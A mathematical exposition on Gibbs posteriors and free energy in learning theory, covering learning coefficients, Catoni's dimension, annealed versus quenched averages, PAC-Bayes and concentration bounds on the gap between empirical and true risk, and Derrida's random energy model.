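The energy θ₁²θ₂² has two parameters but the same learning coefficient λ as the one-parameter bowl θ². Its free energy is lower because of the log log term, by about half at β = 100, so λ alone can be a poor guide to the free energy at moderate temperatures.

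When the energy is a product of powers of the parameters, Lin's rule computes (h + 1)/k for each parameter, where k is its power in the energy and h is its power in the prior density. λ is the smallest of these numbers, and m is how many parameters attain it. Other analytic energies must first be turned into products of powers by a change of variables, which a theorem of Hironaka's guarantees to exist. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through the energy (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network with three parameters. Substituting a = u, b = v and c = uv(vw − 1) turns it into u²v⁴(w² + 1) and multiplies volumes by |uv²|. With h read from |uv²|, the rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for u and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for v. Watanabe needs four such substitutions to cover the whole neighbourhood, and the smallest number overall is λ = 3/4, half of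 the d/2 = 3/2 expected from counting parameters.

Finding the substitutions is hard. Researchers have exact values of λ for particular families, including deep linear networks, but no practical method for networks in general. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara give what they believe is the first algorithm that finds λ exactly for every polynomial in two variables. They applied it to polynomial-activation networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that adding layers can lower λ.

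### Catoni's dimension

Catoni measures the size of a class near its minimum by mean energy instead of volume. For a margin η ≥ 0, his dimension is

D_η = supremum over β of β[π_β(E) − E_min − η],

where π_β(E) is the mean energy under the Gibbs posterior. He defines it for E = R and proves that D_η ≤ log[1/V(η)]. The mean energy at β is never above F_β, and by the low-temperature inequality βF_β is at most β(E_min + η) + log[1/V(η)]. Subtracting β(E_min + η) gives the claim.

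With no margin, D₀ is at least λ, because it is the supremum over all β of β times the excess mean energy, and this product tends to λ as the temperature falls. If V(η) = cη^λ, then at low temperature the excess energy E − E_min under π_β approximately follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/β, which gives the limit λ. For a quadratic minimum, λ is d/2. Physicists call this equipartition, since each quadratic direction contributes 1/(2β) to the mean energy. The product also tends to λ when m > 1, but more slowly. D₀ equals λ in all three rows of the table.

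λ and D₀ can also differ widely. Suppose that one hypothesis in a thousand is best and the other 999 are all worse by the same amount. Then V(η) stops shrinking at 1/1,000, so λ is zero. But D₀ is 4.42, whatever that amount is, because the many worse hypotheses still hold much of the weight at intermediate temperatures. The bound log[1/V(0)] is 6.91. For the four spam filters, D₀ is only 0.30, attained near β = 24, and the bound is 1.39.

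Because D_η covers all temperatures, it controls the free energy at every β ≥ D_η and not only in the limit. The mean energy exceeds E_min + η by at most D_η/β, and by at most 1. Integrating the smaller of these two limits, as Catoni does, gives

F_β ≤ E_min + η + (D_η/β) log(eβ/D_η), with e = 2.718….

D₀ can be infinite if the volume V(η) shrinks faster than any power of η. For example, if V(η) = exp(−1/η), the excess mean energy falls only like 1/√β, so its product with β grows without limit. A positive margin avoids this because log[1/V(η)] is then finite. Catoni expects D₀ to be finite in typical parametric problems.

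Statisticians estimate λ from the same product, β times the excess mean energy, evaluated at one well-chosen temperature. F_β is the average of the mean energy over inverse temperatures from 0 to β, and when m = 1 it is about E_min + λ(log β)/β. The mean energy reaches that value near inverse temperature β/log β. For E = θ² and β = 100, the mean energy at β/log β = 21.7 is 0.0230, close to the free energy of 0.0242. Watanabe proves a version of this for log loss on random samples. Under his conditions, the mean loss at inverse temperature n/log n has the same leading terms as the free energy at n, so a single temperature is enough to approximate −log Z.

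Lau and colleagues adapt the method to large networks. They add a penalty that keeps the weights near a trained solution, sample around it by gradient descent with added noise, and multiply the excess loss by n/log n. In their experiments with an image classifier, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate of λ and raised test accuracy. These estimates deserve some caution because, as Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out, the sampler may not have converged. They also contain sampling noise. By the expansion in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), the noise term on a single sample shrinks relative to the leading term only like 1/√(log n), which is still 0.3 for 50,000 images.

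### Where the Gibbs posterior goes

The reasoning behind the low-temperature inequality also shows that the Gibbs posterior leaves every hypothesis with energy clearly above the minimum. For ε > 0,

π_β(E ≥ E_min + ε) ≤ exp(−βε/2)/V(ε/2).

The numerator of this probability is at most exp(−β(E_min + ε)), while Z is at least V(ε/2) exp(−β(E_min + ε/2)). *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) proves a similar result for energies that are unbounded above.

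If several hypotheses tie for the lowest energy, Laplace's method gives the posterior's limiting weight on each, which this bound doesn't determine. Each minimum contributes in proportion to its prior density times (det H)^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian of E at that minimum, so at equal prior density the wider minima get more weight. Bras credits this result, for finitely many minima with positive definite H, to Hwang's *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980). If E looks like θ² near one minimum and like 100θ² near another, and their prior densities are equal, their weights approach a ratio of 10 to 1. With ten parameters and the same difference of curvature in every direction, the ratio would be 10¹⁰.

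Of two minima with different learning coefficients λ, the one with the smaller λ has all of their combined Gibbs weight in the zero-temperature limit. Athreya and Hwang proved this in 2010 for minima where each coordinate can be rescaled by its own power of the temperature. The unnormalized Gibbs weight falls like β^(−1/4) near a minimum of the form θ⁴ and like β^(−1/2) near one of the form θ². Their ratio grows only like β^(1/4), so at β = 10,000 the flatter minimum has about 91% of the weight. Bras gives a procedure for finding the right powers from the derivatives of E. It works in general when a Taylor expansion of order at most eight is enough to show that the minimum is strict, and needs an extra assumption from order ten on.

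The minimisers can also form curves or surfaces. When they form a union of smooth compact manifolds, Hwang shows that under some smoothness conditions the limiting distribution lies on the manifolds of highest dimension. Energy rises in the fewest directions around these manifolds, so they have the smallest λ. The weight varies along each one, and *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) derives it from the curvature in the directions perpendicular to the manifold.

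The minimisers of θ₁²θ₂² form a cross, since the energy is zero whenever either parameter is zero. At distance x from the centre, the curvature across an arm is proportional to x², so the weight along the arm is proportional to 1/x. The integral of 1/x diverges at x = 0, so all the weight goes to the centre of the cross as β → ∞. But the fraction of the weight with at least one parameter above 0.1 in absolute value is roughly 9.2/log β, which falls below 10% only around β = 10⁴⁰, so the posterior is still spread along the arms at any practical temperature.

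### Zero mass, narrow minima and 0–1 loss

Suppose the prior is uniform on an interval and E is 0.5 everywhere except at a single point, where it is 0. The free energy is 0.5 at every temperature, and so is E_min, because it ignores sets of prior mass zero. An optimiser that happened to try the exceptional point would find a value below the free energy. No point can have a value below the free energy if E is continuous and the prior gives mass to every neighbourhood of the minimiser. Otherwise, one could give the special hypothesis its own prior mass c, so that the free energy exceeds the value of E there by at most log(1/c)/β, but this requires knowing which hypothesis it is before seeing the sample.

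The free energy still converges to a very narrow minimum with positive prior mass, but it may get close only when β is too large to be practical. Suppose a fraction q = 10⁻²⁰ of the prior has energy 0 and the rest has energy 0.5. The two parts have equal posterior weight at β = 2 log(1/q) = 92. The narrow minimum has 0.2% of the weight at β = 80 and 98% at β = 100. The free energy stays near 0.5 until β is about 92, then falls like 46/β, and comes within 0.01 of the minimum only at β = 4,605. In a network with a million weights, if the minimum occupies a tenth of the prior's range in each direction, log(1/q) is 2.3 million. With the same energies, the two parts then have equal weight at β = 4.6 million.

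With 0–1 loss, r takes only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Laplace's method does not apply. But the hypotheses that attain r_min always have positive prior mass, so Catoni can define the dimension of r without a margin, as the supremum of β[π_β(r) − r_min].

A threshold classifier labels a number between 0 and 1 as positive if it exceeds θ. Suppose the prior on θ is uniform and the sample is 1,000 evenly spaced numbers, labelled correctly by the threshold 1/2. The thresholds without errors fill an interval of length 1/1,000, so the free energy is at most log(1,000)/β ≈ 6.9/β. If new numbers are uniformly distributed, the true risk is |θ − 1/2|, which has a kink at its minimum and gives λ = 1.

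At β = 100, −log Z is 3.91 for both r and R, because the steps in r are too small to matter. At β = 10,000, it has levelled off at 6.91 for r, but for R it is 8.52 and still growing like log β. In the strict low-temperature limit, the sample therefore behaves like a finite class with λ = 0. Catoni's dimension for r is about 1 here, far below its upper bound of 6.9 and close to the learning coefficient of the true risk.

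## How averaging over samples brings in the infimum of true risk

As β grows, the free energy tends to r_min if the energy is the empirical risk of one sample, and to R_inf if the energy is the true risk. Because R(θ) is the expectation of r(θ) over samples, averaging over samples can link r_min to R_inf, but we can average in more than one way.

### Three averaged free energies

Write E for the expectation over samples. It can go in three places:

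- quenched free energy: E F_β = −(1/β) E log Z
- annealed free energy: A_β = −(1/β) log E Z
- population free energy: G_β = −(1/β) log [prior average of exp(−βR(θ))]

In the quenched free energy, the expectation over samples is outside the logarithm, and in the annealed free energy it is directly inside. In the population free energy, it is in the exponent, where it turns the empirical risk r into the true risk R.

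The names "annealed" and "quenched" come from the physics of disordered materials. According to *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), the annealed average is the right one when the disorder changes about as quickly as the system's configuration, so that the two reach equilibrium together. Quenched disorder stays fixed as the configuration changes. Learning is a quenched problem because the training sample is fixed while the learner compares hypotheses. The quenched average is usually much harder to compute.

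A small example shows that the three quantities can differ. Suppose labels are fair coin flips, the sample has n = 2 points, and the class consists of "always 1" and "always 0", each with prior probability 1/2. Both hypotheses have true risk 1/2, so R_inf = 1/2. In half of all samples the two labels agree and one hypothesis makes no errors, so r_min = 0. In the other half each hypothesis makes one error, so r_min = 1/2. Averaging over samples gives E r_min = 1/4.

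| | β = 2 | β = 10 | β = 100 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed, A_β | 0.380 | 0.137 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Quenched, E F_β | 0.392 | 0.285 | 0.253 | 0.25 |
| Population, G_β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The quenched free energy tends to E r_min and the population free energy to R_inf. The annealed free energy tends to neither.

### Why A_β ≤ E F_β ≤ G_β

The left inequality is Jensen's. The logarithm is concave, so E log Z ≤ log E Z, and multiplying by −1/β reverses the sign.

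Catoni proves the right inequality from the variational identity:

1. On every sample, F_β ≤ ρ(r) + KL(ρ, π)/β for every distribution ρ over hypotheses.
2. Choose a ρ that does not depend on the sample and take expectations. Since E r(θ) = R(θ), this gives E F_β ≤ ρ(R) + KL(ρ, π)/β.
3. By the same identity with R as the energy, the smallest value of the right side over all ρ is G_β.

This uses only one property of the data, E r(θ) = R(θ). Letting β go to infinity at fixed n again gives E r_min ≤ R_inf.

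Both inequalities also follow from a single minimisation. Let P be the distribution of samples, let Q be any joint distribution of a hypothesis and a sample, and minimise

(average of r under Q) + KL(Q, π × P)/β.

With no restriction on Q, the minimum is A_β. If the samples must keep their true distribution P under Q, the minimum is E F_β. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) derives this value by optimizing the learning algorithm's trade-off between training error and dependence on the data. If the hypothesis must also be independent of the sample under Q, the minimum is G_β. Each restriction leaves fewer choices of Q, so it cannot lower the minimum.

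So the annealed calculation lets the sample adapt to the hypothesis, with a penalty of 1/β per unit of relative entropy. *Annealed averages in spin and matrix models* (2021) describes the same effect in magnets with random couplings. When the couplings can adjust, the system at low temperature reaches configurations with energy well below that of any configuration in the quenched system.

### The function Φ

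The annealed free energy is still the useful one for proofs, because for independent data one can calculate it. Take 0–1 loss and one hypothesis θ, and let a = β/n. Each data point contributes a factor exp(−a) to exp(−βr(θ)) if θ gets it wrong, which happens with probability R(θ), and a factor 1 otherwise. The expectation of a product of independent factors is the product of their expectations:

E exp(−βr(θ)) = [1 − (1 − e^(−a)) R(θ)]ⁿ = exp(−βΦ_a(R(θ))),

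where

Φ_a(p) = −(1/a) log[1 − (1 − e^(−a)) p].

Catoni introduced this family of functions for his bounds. Averaging over the prior gives

A_β = −(1/β) log [prior average of exp(−βΦ_a(R(θ)))].

The annealed free energy is therefore the population free energy with Φ_a(R) in place of R. For a > 0, Φ_a increases from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 and is less than p in between. For a classifier with true risk R = 0.2, Φ_a(R) is 0.192 at a = 0.1, 0.135 at a = 1 and 0.022 at a = 10.

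Statisticians use the same construction for losses of any kind. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) calls −(1/a) log E exp(−aU) the annealed expectation of a random variable U, a term from statistical mechanics. As a goes to zero, the annealed expectation of a bounded variable increases to the ordinary expectation. If the loss can take values between 0 and 1, its annealed expectation is at least Φ_a of its mean, because e^(−ax) lies below the line 1 − (1 − e^(−a))x. The formula for A_β then becomes a lower bound.

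Hoeffding's lemma says how far Φ_a can fall below p. The second derivative of log E exp(−aU) in a is the variance of U under a reweighted distribution. A variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4. Integrating twice gives log E exp(−aU) ≤ −ap + a²/8, and so

Φ_a(p) ≥ p − a/8.

Putting this into the formula for A_β lowers every risk by at most β/(8n), which leads to

G_β − β/(8n) ≤ A_β ≤ E F_β ≤ G_β.

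All three free energies lie in a band of width β/(8n), so they are nearly equal when β is much smaller than n.

Physicists say that the annealed approximation becomes exact at high temperature, a result that *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) relies on for a type of two-layer network. The term "high temperature" can be confusing because *SETOL* (2025), a theory of neural network layers, multiplies the total error on the sample by β, while Catoni multiplies the average error. In *SETOL*'s convention, high temperature means that β/n is small in the notation used here. With n = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, a hypothesis with an extra 1% of errors has its weight reduced by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the temperature is low by the standard of the low-temperature inequality. Yet β/n is 0.01, and the three free energies agree to within 0.00125. Catoni's method needs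 β to be large and β/n to be small.

### From the free energies to the two minima

V_R(η) denotes the prior mass of hypotheses whose true risk is within η of R_inf, and V_r(η) denotes the prior mass of those whose empirical risk is within η of r_min.

1. *The empirical risk is unbiased.* Hence E F_β ≤ G_β.
2. *The prior gives some mass to nearly optimal hypotheses.* By the low-temperature inequality, G_β ≤ R_inf + η + (1/β) log[1/V_R(η)] for every η > 0.
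3. *Losses lie in [0,1] and the data points are independent.* Hence A_β ≥ Φ_{β/n}(R_inf) ≥ R_inf − β/(8n), and E F_β is at least as large as A_β.
4. Together these enclose the quenched free energy:
 R_inf − β/(8n) ≤ E F_β ≤ R_inf + η + (1/β) log[1/V_R(η)].
5. *The prior also gives enough mass to hypotheses that are nearly optimal on the sample.* The low-temperature inequality applied to r gives, after averaging over samples,
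 E r_min ≤ E F_β ≤ E r_min + η + D/β, where D = E log[1/V_r(η)].

Steps 4 and 5 locate the same number, E F_β, once relative to R_inf and once relative to E r_min. Eliminating it leaves

R_inf − E r_min ≤ β/(8n) + η + D/β.

The first term grows with β and the last one shrinks. They balance at β = √(8nD), where the bound is η + √(D/(2n)).

For M hypotheses with a uniform prior, we can set η = 0. At least one hypothesis attains r_min, so V_r(0) ≥ 1/M and D ≤ log M. With β = √(8n log M), this gives the two-sided bound

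0 ≤ R_inf − E r_min ≤ √(log M/(2n)).

For the thousand independent classifiers with true risk 0.2 and a sample of 1,000 points, β is about 235 and the upper bound on 0.2 − E r_min is 0.059. So E r_min ≥ 0.141, while the actual value is about 0.16.

Some of the loss comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for a variance of 1/4 when the variance of one classifier's error is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Keeping Φ avoids this loss and gives the bound E r_min ≥ Φ_{β/n}(0.2) − (log 1,000)/β. The right side is largest at β ≈ 314, where Φ is 0.176 and the second term is 0.022, so E r_min ≥ 0.154. This bound is still about half a percentage point too low.

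The annealed free energy also depends on how many hypotheses have true risk close to the minimum. Suppose one classifier has true risk 0.2 and the other 999 have true risk 0.5. The bound E r_min ≥ A_β − (log M)/β still holds, but the 999 poor classifiers contribute almost nothing to E Z. At β = 40, the bound gives E r_min ≥ 0.196, so the gap between the minima is at most 0.004. The cruder bound on this gap is still 0.059 because it depends only on M and n.

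For 0–1 loss, however, A_β and G_β depend only on the true risks and the prior, not on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. If the thousand classifiers are all copies of one, the gap is zero, but only the quenched free energy changes. F_β is then the empirical risk of the single classifier, whose expectation is 0.2 at every temperature. A positive lower bound on the gap therefore has to come from the quenched free energy itself, and neither Jensen's inequality nor Catoni's can give one.

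### The order of limits

The log-Laplace transform that Catoni's introduction proposes for relating min r to inf R is

−(1/λ) log ∫∫ exp[−λr(θ, ω)] π(dθ) P(dω),

with λ for β and ω for the sample. The average over samples is inside the logarithm, so this is A_β. If one holds n fixed and lets β grow, it tends to neither of the two minima he names.

To find the limit of A_β, we can treat a pair (hypothesis, sample) as the state of the system and π × P as the prior. The low-temperature inequality then applies to this larger system, whose ground state is the best hypothesis on the most favorable sample. With 0–1 loss, the lowest energy is zero unless almost every hypothesis errs with probability 1, because any other hypothesis has some chance of making no errors on n points. For a single classifier with true risk 0.2, E r_min and R_inf are both 0.2, but A_β falls to 0.135 at β = n and to 0.022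 at β = 10n.

Rare samples cause this. Ros explains that the average of an exponentially large quantity usually comes from exceptional realisations of the disorder, since even a very small probability can lose out against a larger exponent. Z behaves this way when β is comparable to n. At β = 811, the samples that contribute most to E exp(−βr) for one of our classifiers are those on which it makes about 100 errors in 1,000 rather than 200. The probability of 100 errors or fewer is about 10⁻¹⁷. At β = 314, the dominant samples have about 154 errors, only slightly fewer than the best of a thousand classifiers makes on an average sample. (That makes 314 a natural choice of β here.)

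The remedy is to let n grow faster than β. If β → ∞ while β/n → 0, as with β = √n, then G_β tends to R_inf and the gaps between the three free energies shrink to zero, so the other two also tend to R_inf. Catoni states this condition in terms of λ and the sample size N, and shows that under it the expected true risk of the Gibbs posterior approaches inf R.

This convergence to R_inf holds however rich the class is, even when r_min is far below R_inf. Suppose again that the labels are coin flips, and that the class can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of the sample, with equal prior mass on each. Then r_min = 0 on every sample and R_inf = 1/2. A predictor drawn from the prior gets each label right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so Z = [(1 + e^(−β/n))/2]ⁿ on every sample, and the free energy is Φ_{β/n}(1/2). With n = 1,000 it is 0.488 at β = 100, 0.380 at β = 1,000 and 0.069 at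 β = 10,000. The free energy stays near the infimum of true risk while β is well below n, and approaches the minimum empirical risk only when β is well above n. It is not close to both at any temperature, because step 5 fails. V_r(0) is only 2^(−n), so D = n log 2.

In a smaller class, with M hypotheses, F_β is near r_min once β is much larger than log M, and E F_β can fall below R_inf by at most β/(8n). If log M is much smaller than n, both errors are small for any β much larger than log M and much smaller than n.

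The condition β/n → 0 matters less when R_inf is close to zero, because Φ_a(0) = 0 for every a. If R_inf = 0, then E r_min = 0 too, and all three free energies have the same limit. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found a similar difference when they compared approximations with the exact theory of learning in a perceptron, a network with a single unit. The annealed theory predicted generalisation very well for realisable rules, which some setting of the weights reproduces perfectly, but generally got the shape of the learning curve wrong for unrealisable ones.

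### From the average sample to a single one

F_β is usually near its expectation at every temperature, which makes a statement about E F_β useful to a learner who has only one sample. This is because replacing one data point changes the empirical risk of each hypothesis by at most 1/n, so exp(−βr(θ)), and therefore Z, changes by a factor between e^(−β/n) and e^(β/n). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β shows that F_β changes by at most 1/n. The minimum empirical risk also changes by at most 1/n.

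McDiarmid's inequality covers functions of independent data points that no single replacement can change by more than a given amount. Here it says that

Pr(F_β − E F_β > t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

with the same bound for deviations below the mean, and both also hold for r_min. The right side does not contain β or the size of the class. With 1,000 data points, F_β and r_min are each within 0.043 of their expectations on at least 95% of samples. In the terminology of *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), they are self-averaging: the probability of a noticeable deviation from the mean vanishes as the system grows. Z itself is not. At β = 235, a shift of one standard deviation in a single classifier's empirical risk, 0.0126, changes exp(−βr) by a factor of about 20.

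Maurer and Pontil (2018), in *Empirical bounds for functions with weak interactions*, measure how much log Z changes when one data point changes, and how much that change depends on the other data points. They bound the first by β/n and the second by 2β²/n², so both bounds loosen as β grows. Dividing by β to get from log Z to F_β gives bounds of 1/n and 2β/n². The first, which McDiarmid's inequality uses, no longer depends on temperature, but the second still grows with β.

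The second limit is used for a Bernstein-type inequality, which can exploit a small variance. This would help with the thousand classifiers, where the standard deviation of r_min is about 0.004 but McDiarmid's inequality allows for 0.016. However, when the Bernstein inequality is applied to F_β with n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, it contains an extra term of roughly 0.009β. Above about β = 4, this term alone exceeds the entire one-sided McDiarmid bound of 0.039. McDiarmid's simpler inequality is therefore better at the temperatures that relate the two minima.

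Although E r_min ≤ R_inf, r_min can exceed R_inf on a single sample. Concentration limits the excess. With probability at least 1 − δ, r_min is at most R_inf + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is R_inf + 0.039 in the example.

In the other direction, a more direct route works better. Markov's inequality says that Z exceeds (E Z)/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise F_β ≥ A_β − (1/β) log(1/δ). Adding the steps for a finite class and choosing the best β gives

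R_inf − r_min ≤ √(log(M/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is exactly the bound that follows from Alquier's union bound, 0.070 for the thousand classifiers at δ = 0.05. So for a finite class and this crude form of the result, free energy reproduces what one gets by adding up failure probabilities.

Haussler, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that the annealed approximation is close to a union bound. Their basic bound sums (1 − R(θ))ⁿ over all hypotheses whose true risk exceeds some tolerance. This sum is the expected number of such hypotheses that make no error on the sample. It is also the zero-temperature limit of M × E Z when only those hypotheses are counted. They get a tighter bound by grouping the hypotheses into shells of equal true risk, whereas the standard argument treats each one as if it had the lowest true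 risk among them. The calculation with 999 poor classifiers improved on √(log M/(2n)) for the same reason. They also note that the sum diverges for infinite classes. A prior average stays finite, but its logarithm can still be too large to be useful.

### How much each premise matters

The argument needs an upper bound on E exp(−βr(θ)). When losses are non-negative, very large ones only make the exponential smaller, so this step doesn't require losses to be bounded above. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) therefore requires a condition only on how the loss behaves below its mean, and shows that a finite second moment is enough.

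*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) has a simple version. For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. If the expected squared loss of every hypothesis is at most s, it follows that

E exp(−βr(θ)) ≤ exp(−βR(θ) + β²s/(2n)).

The term βs/(2n) now replaces β/(8n) in the bound on the gap, which becomes √(2s log M/n) for M hypotheses. The second moment of a 0–1 loss equals its mean, so s is 0.2 for the thousand classifiers and the bound is 0.053, slightly better than the 0.059 from Hoeffding's lemma. The bound can be much worse when losses are large. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) notes that the second moment includes the square of the mean and can far exceed the variance.

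A loss with no upper limit weakens concentration more, because a single outlier can raise r_min by any amount and McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies. The argument from Markov's inequality still holds, so r_min remains unlikely to fall far below R_inf.

Catoni assumes that the data points are independent but lets each have its own distribution. R(θ) is then the average of the error probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the formula for E exp(−βr(θ)) becomes an upper bound, which is enough for the argument.

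Dependence between data points is a more serious problem. If the 1,000 points are really 100 points repeated ten times each, every r(θ) is still unbiased, so E r_min ≤ R_inf still holds. But the lower bound of 0.141 fails, because the best of the thousand classifiers now has an average empirical risk of about 0.08. The bound becomes valid again if n is set to 100, the number of independent points, which lowers the bound to 0.014.

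In *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism*, McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel (2019) study observations from a stationary ergodic process, whose long-run averages converge even though successive values may depend on each other. Their models have internal states that evolve over time. They sum the losses, which amounts to β = n, and prove that −(1/n) log Z converges almost surely to the minimum over θ of an expected loss plus a divergence from the model. If the loss is multiplied by a further factor λ and the resulting minimum is divided by λ, the divergence drops out as λ → ∞, leaving only the smallest expected loss.

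In this result n goes to infinity before the temperature goes to zero, the reverse of the order when the sample is held fixed. The limit also differs from R_inf as defined here, because the minimisation is over all couplings of the model's states to the observations, so the states may depend on the data. McGoff and colleagues identify this minimisation with the problem that governs empirical risk minimisation for such systems. Their theorem shows that a free energy limit exists well beyond independent data, but it gives no explicit error term comparable to β/(8n).

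In a continuous class, D takes the place of log M. It measures how little prior mass lies on nearly best hypotheses for a typical sample. Take, for example, threshold classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior, 1,000 uniformly distributed data points and coin-flip labels. All thresholds between two neighbouring points have the same empirical risk, so D is at most the expected value of log(1/length) for one such interval, which is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5. This is only slightly more than log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, the value of log M for a thousand separate hypotheses. The resulting bound on the gap is 0.061, while the actual gap is about 0.025, by a standard formula for the expected minimum of a random walk.

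Nobody knows the value of D for neural networks, but *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) estimates what it would have to be in one case. Explaining a test error of 1% after training on 10,000 images of handwritten digits would require the networks with training error below 0.001 to have a prior mass of about e^(−100). Maurer finds this requirement encouragingly mild, but no feasible number of draws from the prior could confirm that it holds.

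If that figure held on average over samples, with r_min = 0, then D = 100 and η = 0.001, and the simple bound would place R_inf below 0.072. Using Φ at β = 25,000 would lower the bound to 0.0135. This β is 2.5 times n, which does not weaken the bound because the risk is so close to zero.

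## Independent hypotheses: the random energy model

A positive lower bound on the gap between the two minima has to come from the quenched free energy, which depends on how the hypotheses' errors are related. The simplest assumption is that the errors are independent. The quenched free energy then has an explicit formula for large classes, which physicists have known since 1980.

Spin glasses are magnetic materials in which the couplings between atoms are random. A system of N two-valued spins has 2^N configurations, and the random couplings give each one a random energy. In *The Random Energy Model*, Bernard Derrida (1980) kept the number of configurations and the bell-shaped distribution of their energies, but made the energies independent. He called this a crude approximation to realistic models, but it made the model exactly solvable.

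For a learner, hypotheses take the place of configurations. There are M hypotheses, each with prior probability 1/M and true risk R. Their empirical risks are independent normal variables with mean R and variance s²/n, where s² is the variance of the loss on one data point. The thousand classifiers fit this description with M = 1,000, n = 1,000, R = 0.2 and s = 0.4, so the empirical risk of each has standard deviation 0.0126.

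The normal approximation is reasonable if log M is much smaller than n. For a class that produces all 2ⁿ labellings of coin-flip data, the model would give a minimum empirical risk of −0.09, an impossible negative value.

### Counting hypotheses at each level

How many of the M hypotheses have an empirical risk of R − x or less? On average, about

exp(log M − nx²/(2s²)),

if one keeps only the exponential factors. The exponent is positive up to

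x_c = s√(2 log M/n)

and negative beyond it.

This is an average over samples, but it is also informative about a single sample because the hypotheses are independent. The number of hypotheses below a given level is binomial, so its variance is at most its mean. If the mean is 10,000, the standard deviation is at most 100, and nearly every sample has close to 10,000 such hypotheses. If the mean is far below one, nearly every sample has none. Kistler (2014), in *Derrida's random energy models*, calls the first case "quenched = annealed", because the logarithm of the actual count agrees with the logarithm of the expected count.

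For the thousand classifiers, the normal distribution gives these expected numbers:

| Empirical risk at most | Expected number of classifiers |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 215 |
| 0.18 | 57 |
| 0.17 | 9 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.153 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 |

Now sort the terms of M × Z = Σ exp(−βr(θ)) by level. Hypotheses near R − x together contribute about

exp(log M − nx²/(2s²) − βR + βx).

This is largest at x = βs²/n. If that point lies within x_c, it dominates the sum. If it lies beyond x_c, a typical sample has no hypotheses there, and the largest contribution comes from the edge, x = x_c. The change happens at

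β_c = √(2n log M)/s,

which is about 294 for the thousand classifiers. Inserting the two values of x and dividing by M gives, to leading order,

F_β = R − βs²/(2n) for β ≤ β_c,

F_β = R − s√(2 log M/n) + (log M)/β for β ≥ β_c.

At β_c both formulas equal R − x_c/2, because (log M)/β_c and β_c s²/(2n) are both x_c/2. Their slopes also agree, at −s²/(2n), but the second derivative jumps. The second derivative of −log Z is minus the variance of the empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior, so this variance is s²/n up to β_c and, to leading order, zero beyond it. Derrida reports the same jump as a discontinuity in the specific heat.

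The first formula is also the annealed free energy. For a normal variable, E exp(−βr) = exp(−βR + β²s²/(2n)) exactly, so A_β = R − βs²/(2n) at every temperature. The quenched free energy matches it up to β_c and then levels off towards R − x_c, the leading-order value of the minimum empirical risk.

### What freezing does to the posterior

For small y, the number of hypotheses whose empirical risk is within y of the minimum grows like exp(β_c y), while the Gibbs weight of a hypothesis at distance y falls like exp(−βy). If β is below β_c, the number grows faster than the weight falls, and the posterior spreads over many mediocre hypotheses. If β is above β_c, the weight falls faster, and the few hypotheses nearest the minimum hold almost all the posterior weight. Physicists call this change freezing. For the thousand classifiers, the typical distance between the lowest empirical risks is about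 1/β_c = 0.0034, or three to four errors on the sample.

Below the critical temperature, the energy equals the ground-state energy to leading order, and Derrida describes the system as completely frozen in its ground state. Several hypotheses can still share the weight, however, as measured by the probability that two independent draws from the Gibbs posterior pick the same hypothesis. Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, show that for large systems this probability, averaged over samples, tends to zero for β up to β_c and to 1 − β_c/β beyond. At β = 2β_c, the limit is only 1/2.

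The same probability appears in an identity that holds for normal risks at any M and β. If q is its average over samples, the expected empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior is

R − (βs²/n)(1 − q).

While q is near zero, raising β keeps lowering the average risk. After freezing, 1 − q is inversely proportional to β, and the average risk stays at R − x_c.

| β | Annealed A_β | Quenched E F_β (leading order) | Mean empirical risk (leading order) | Chance that two draws agree (large-system limit) |
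|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 294 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 588 | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.71 |

### Where the general bound becomes tight

For any finite class with a uniform prior, two inequalities bound the minimum empirical risk from below:

E r_min ≥ E F_β − (log M)/β ≥ A_β − (log M)/β.

In the random energy model, the first inequality is tight to leading order once the posterior has frozen, because F_β then exceeds the minimum by (log M)/β. The second is tight to leading order until the posterior freezes, so β_c is the only temperature at which both are tight to leading order.

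The temperature β_c also maximises the bound. The right side is R − βs²/(2n) − (log M)/β, and its derivative is zero at β = √(2n log M)/s, which is β_c. The maximum is R − s√(2 log M/n), which equals the minimum empirical risk to leading order. So for independent, equally good hypotheses, the simple argument with the annealed free energy gives the right size of the gap, including the constant.

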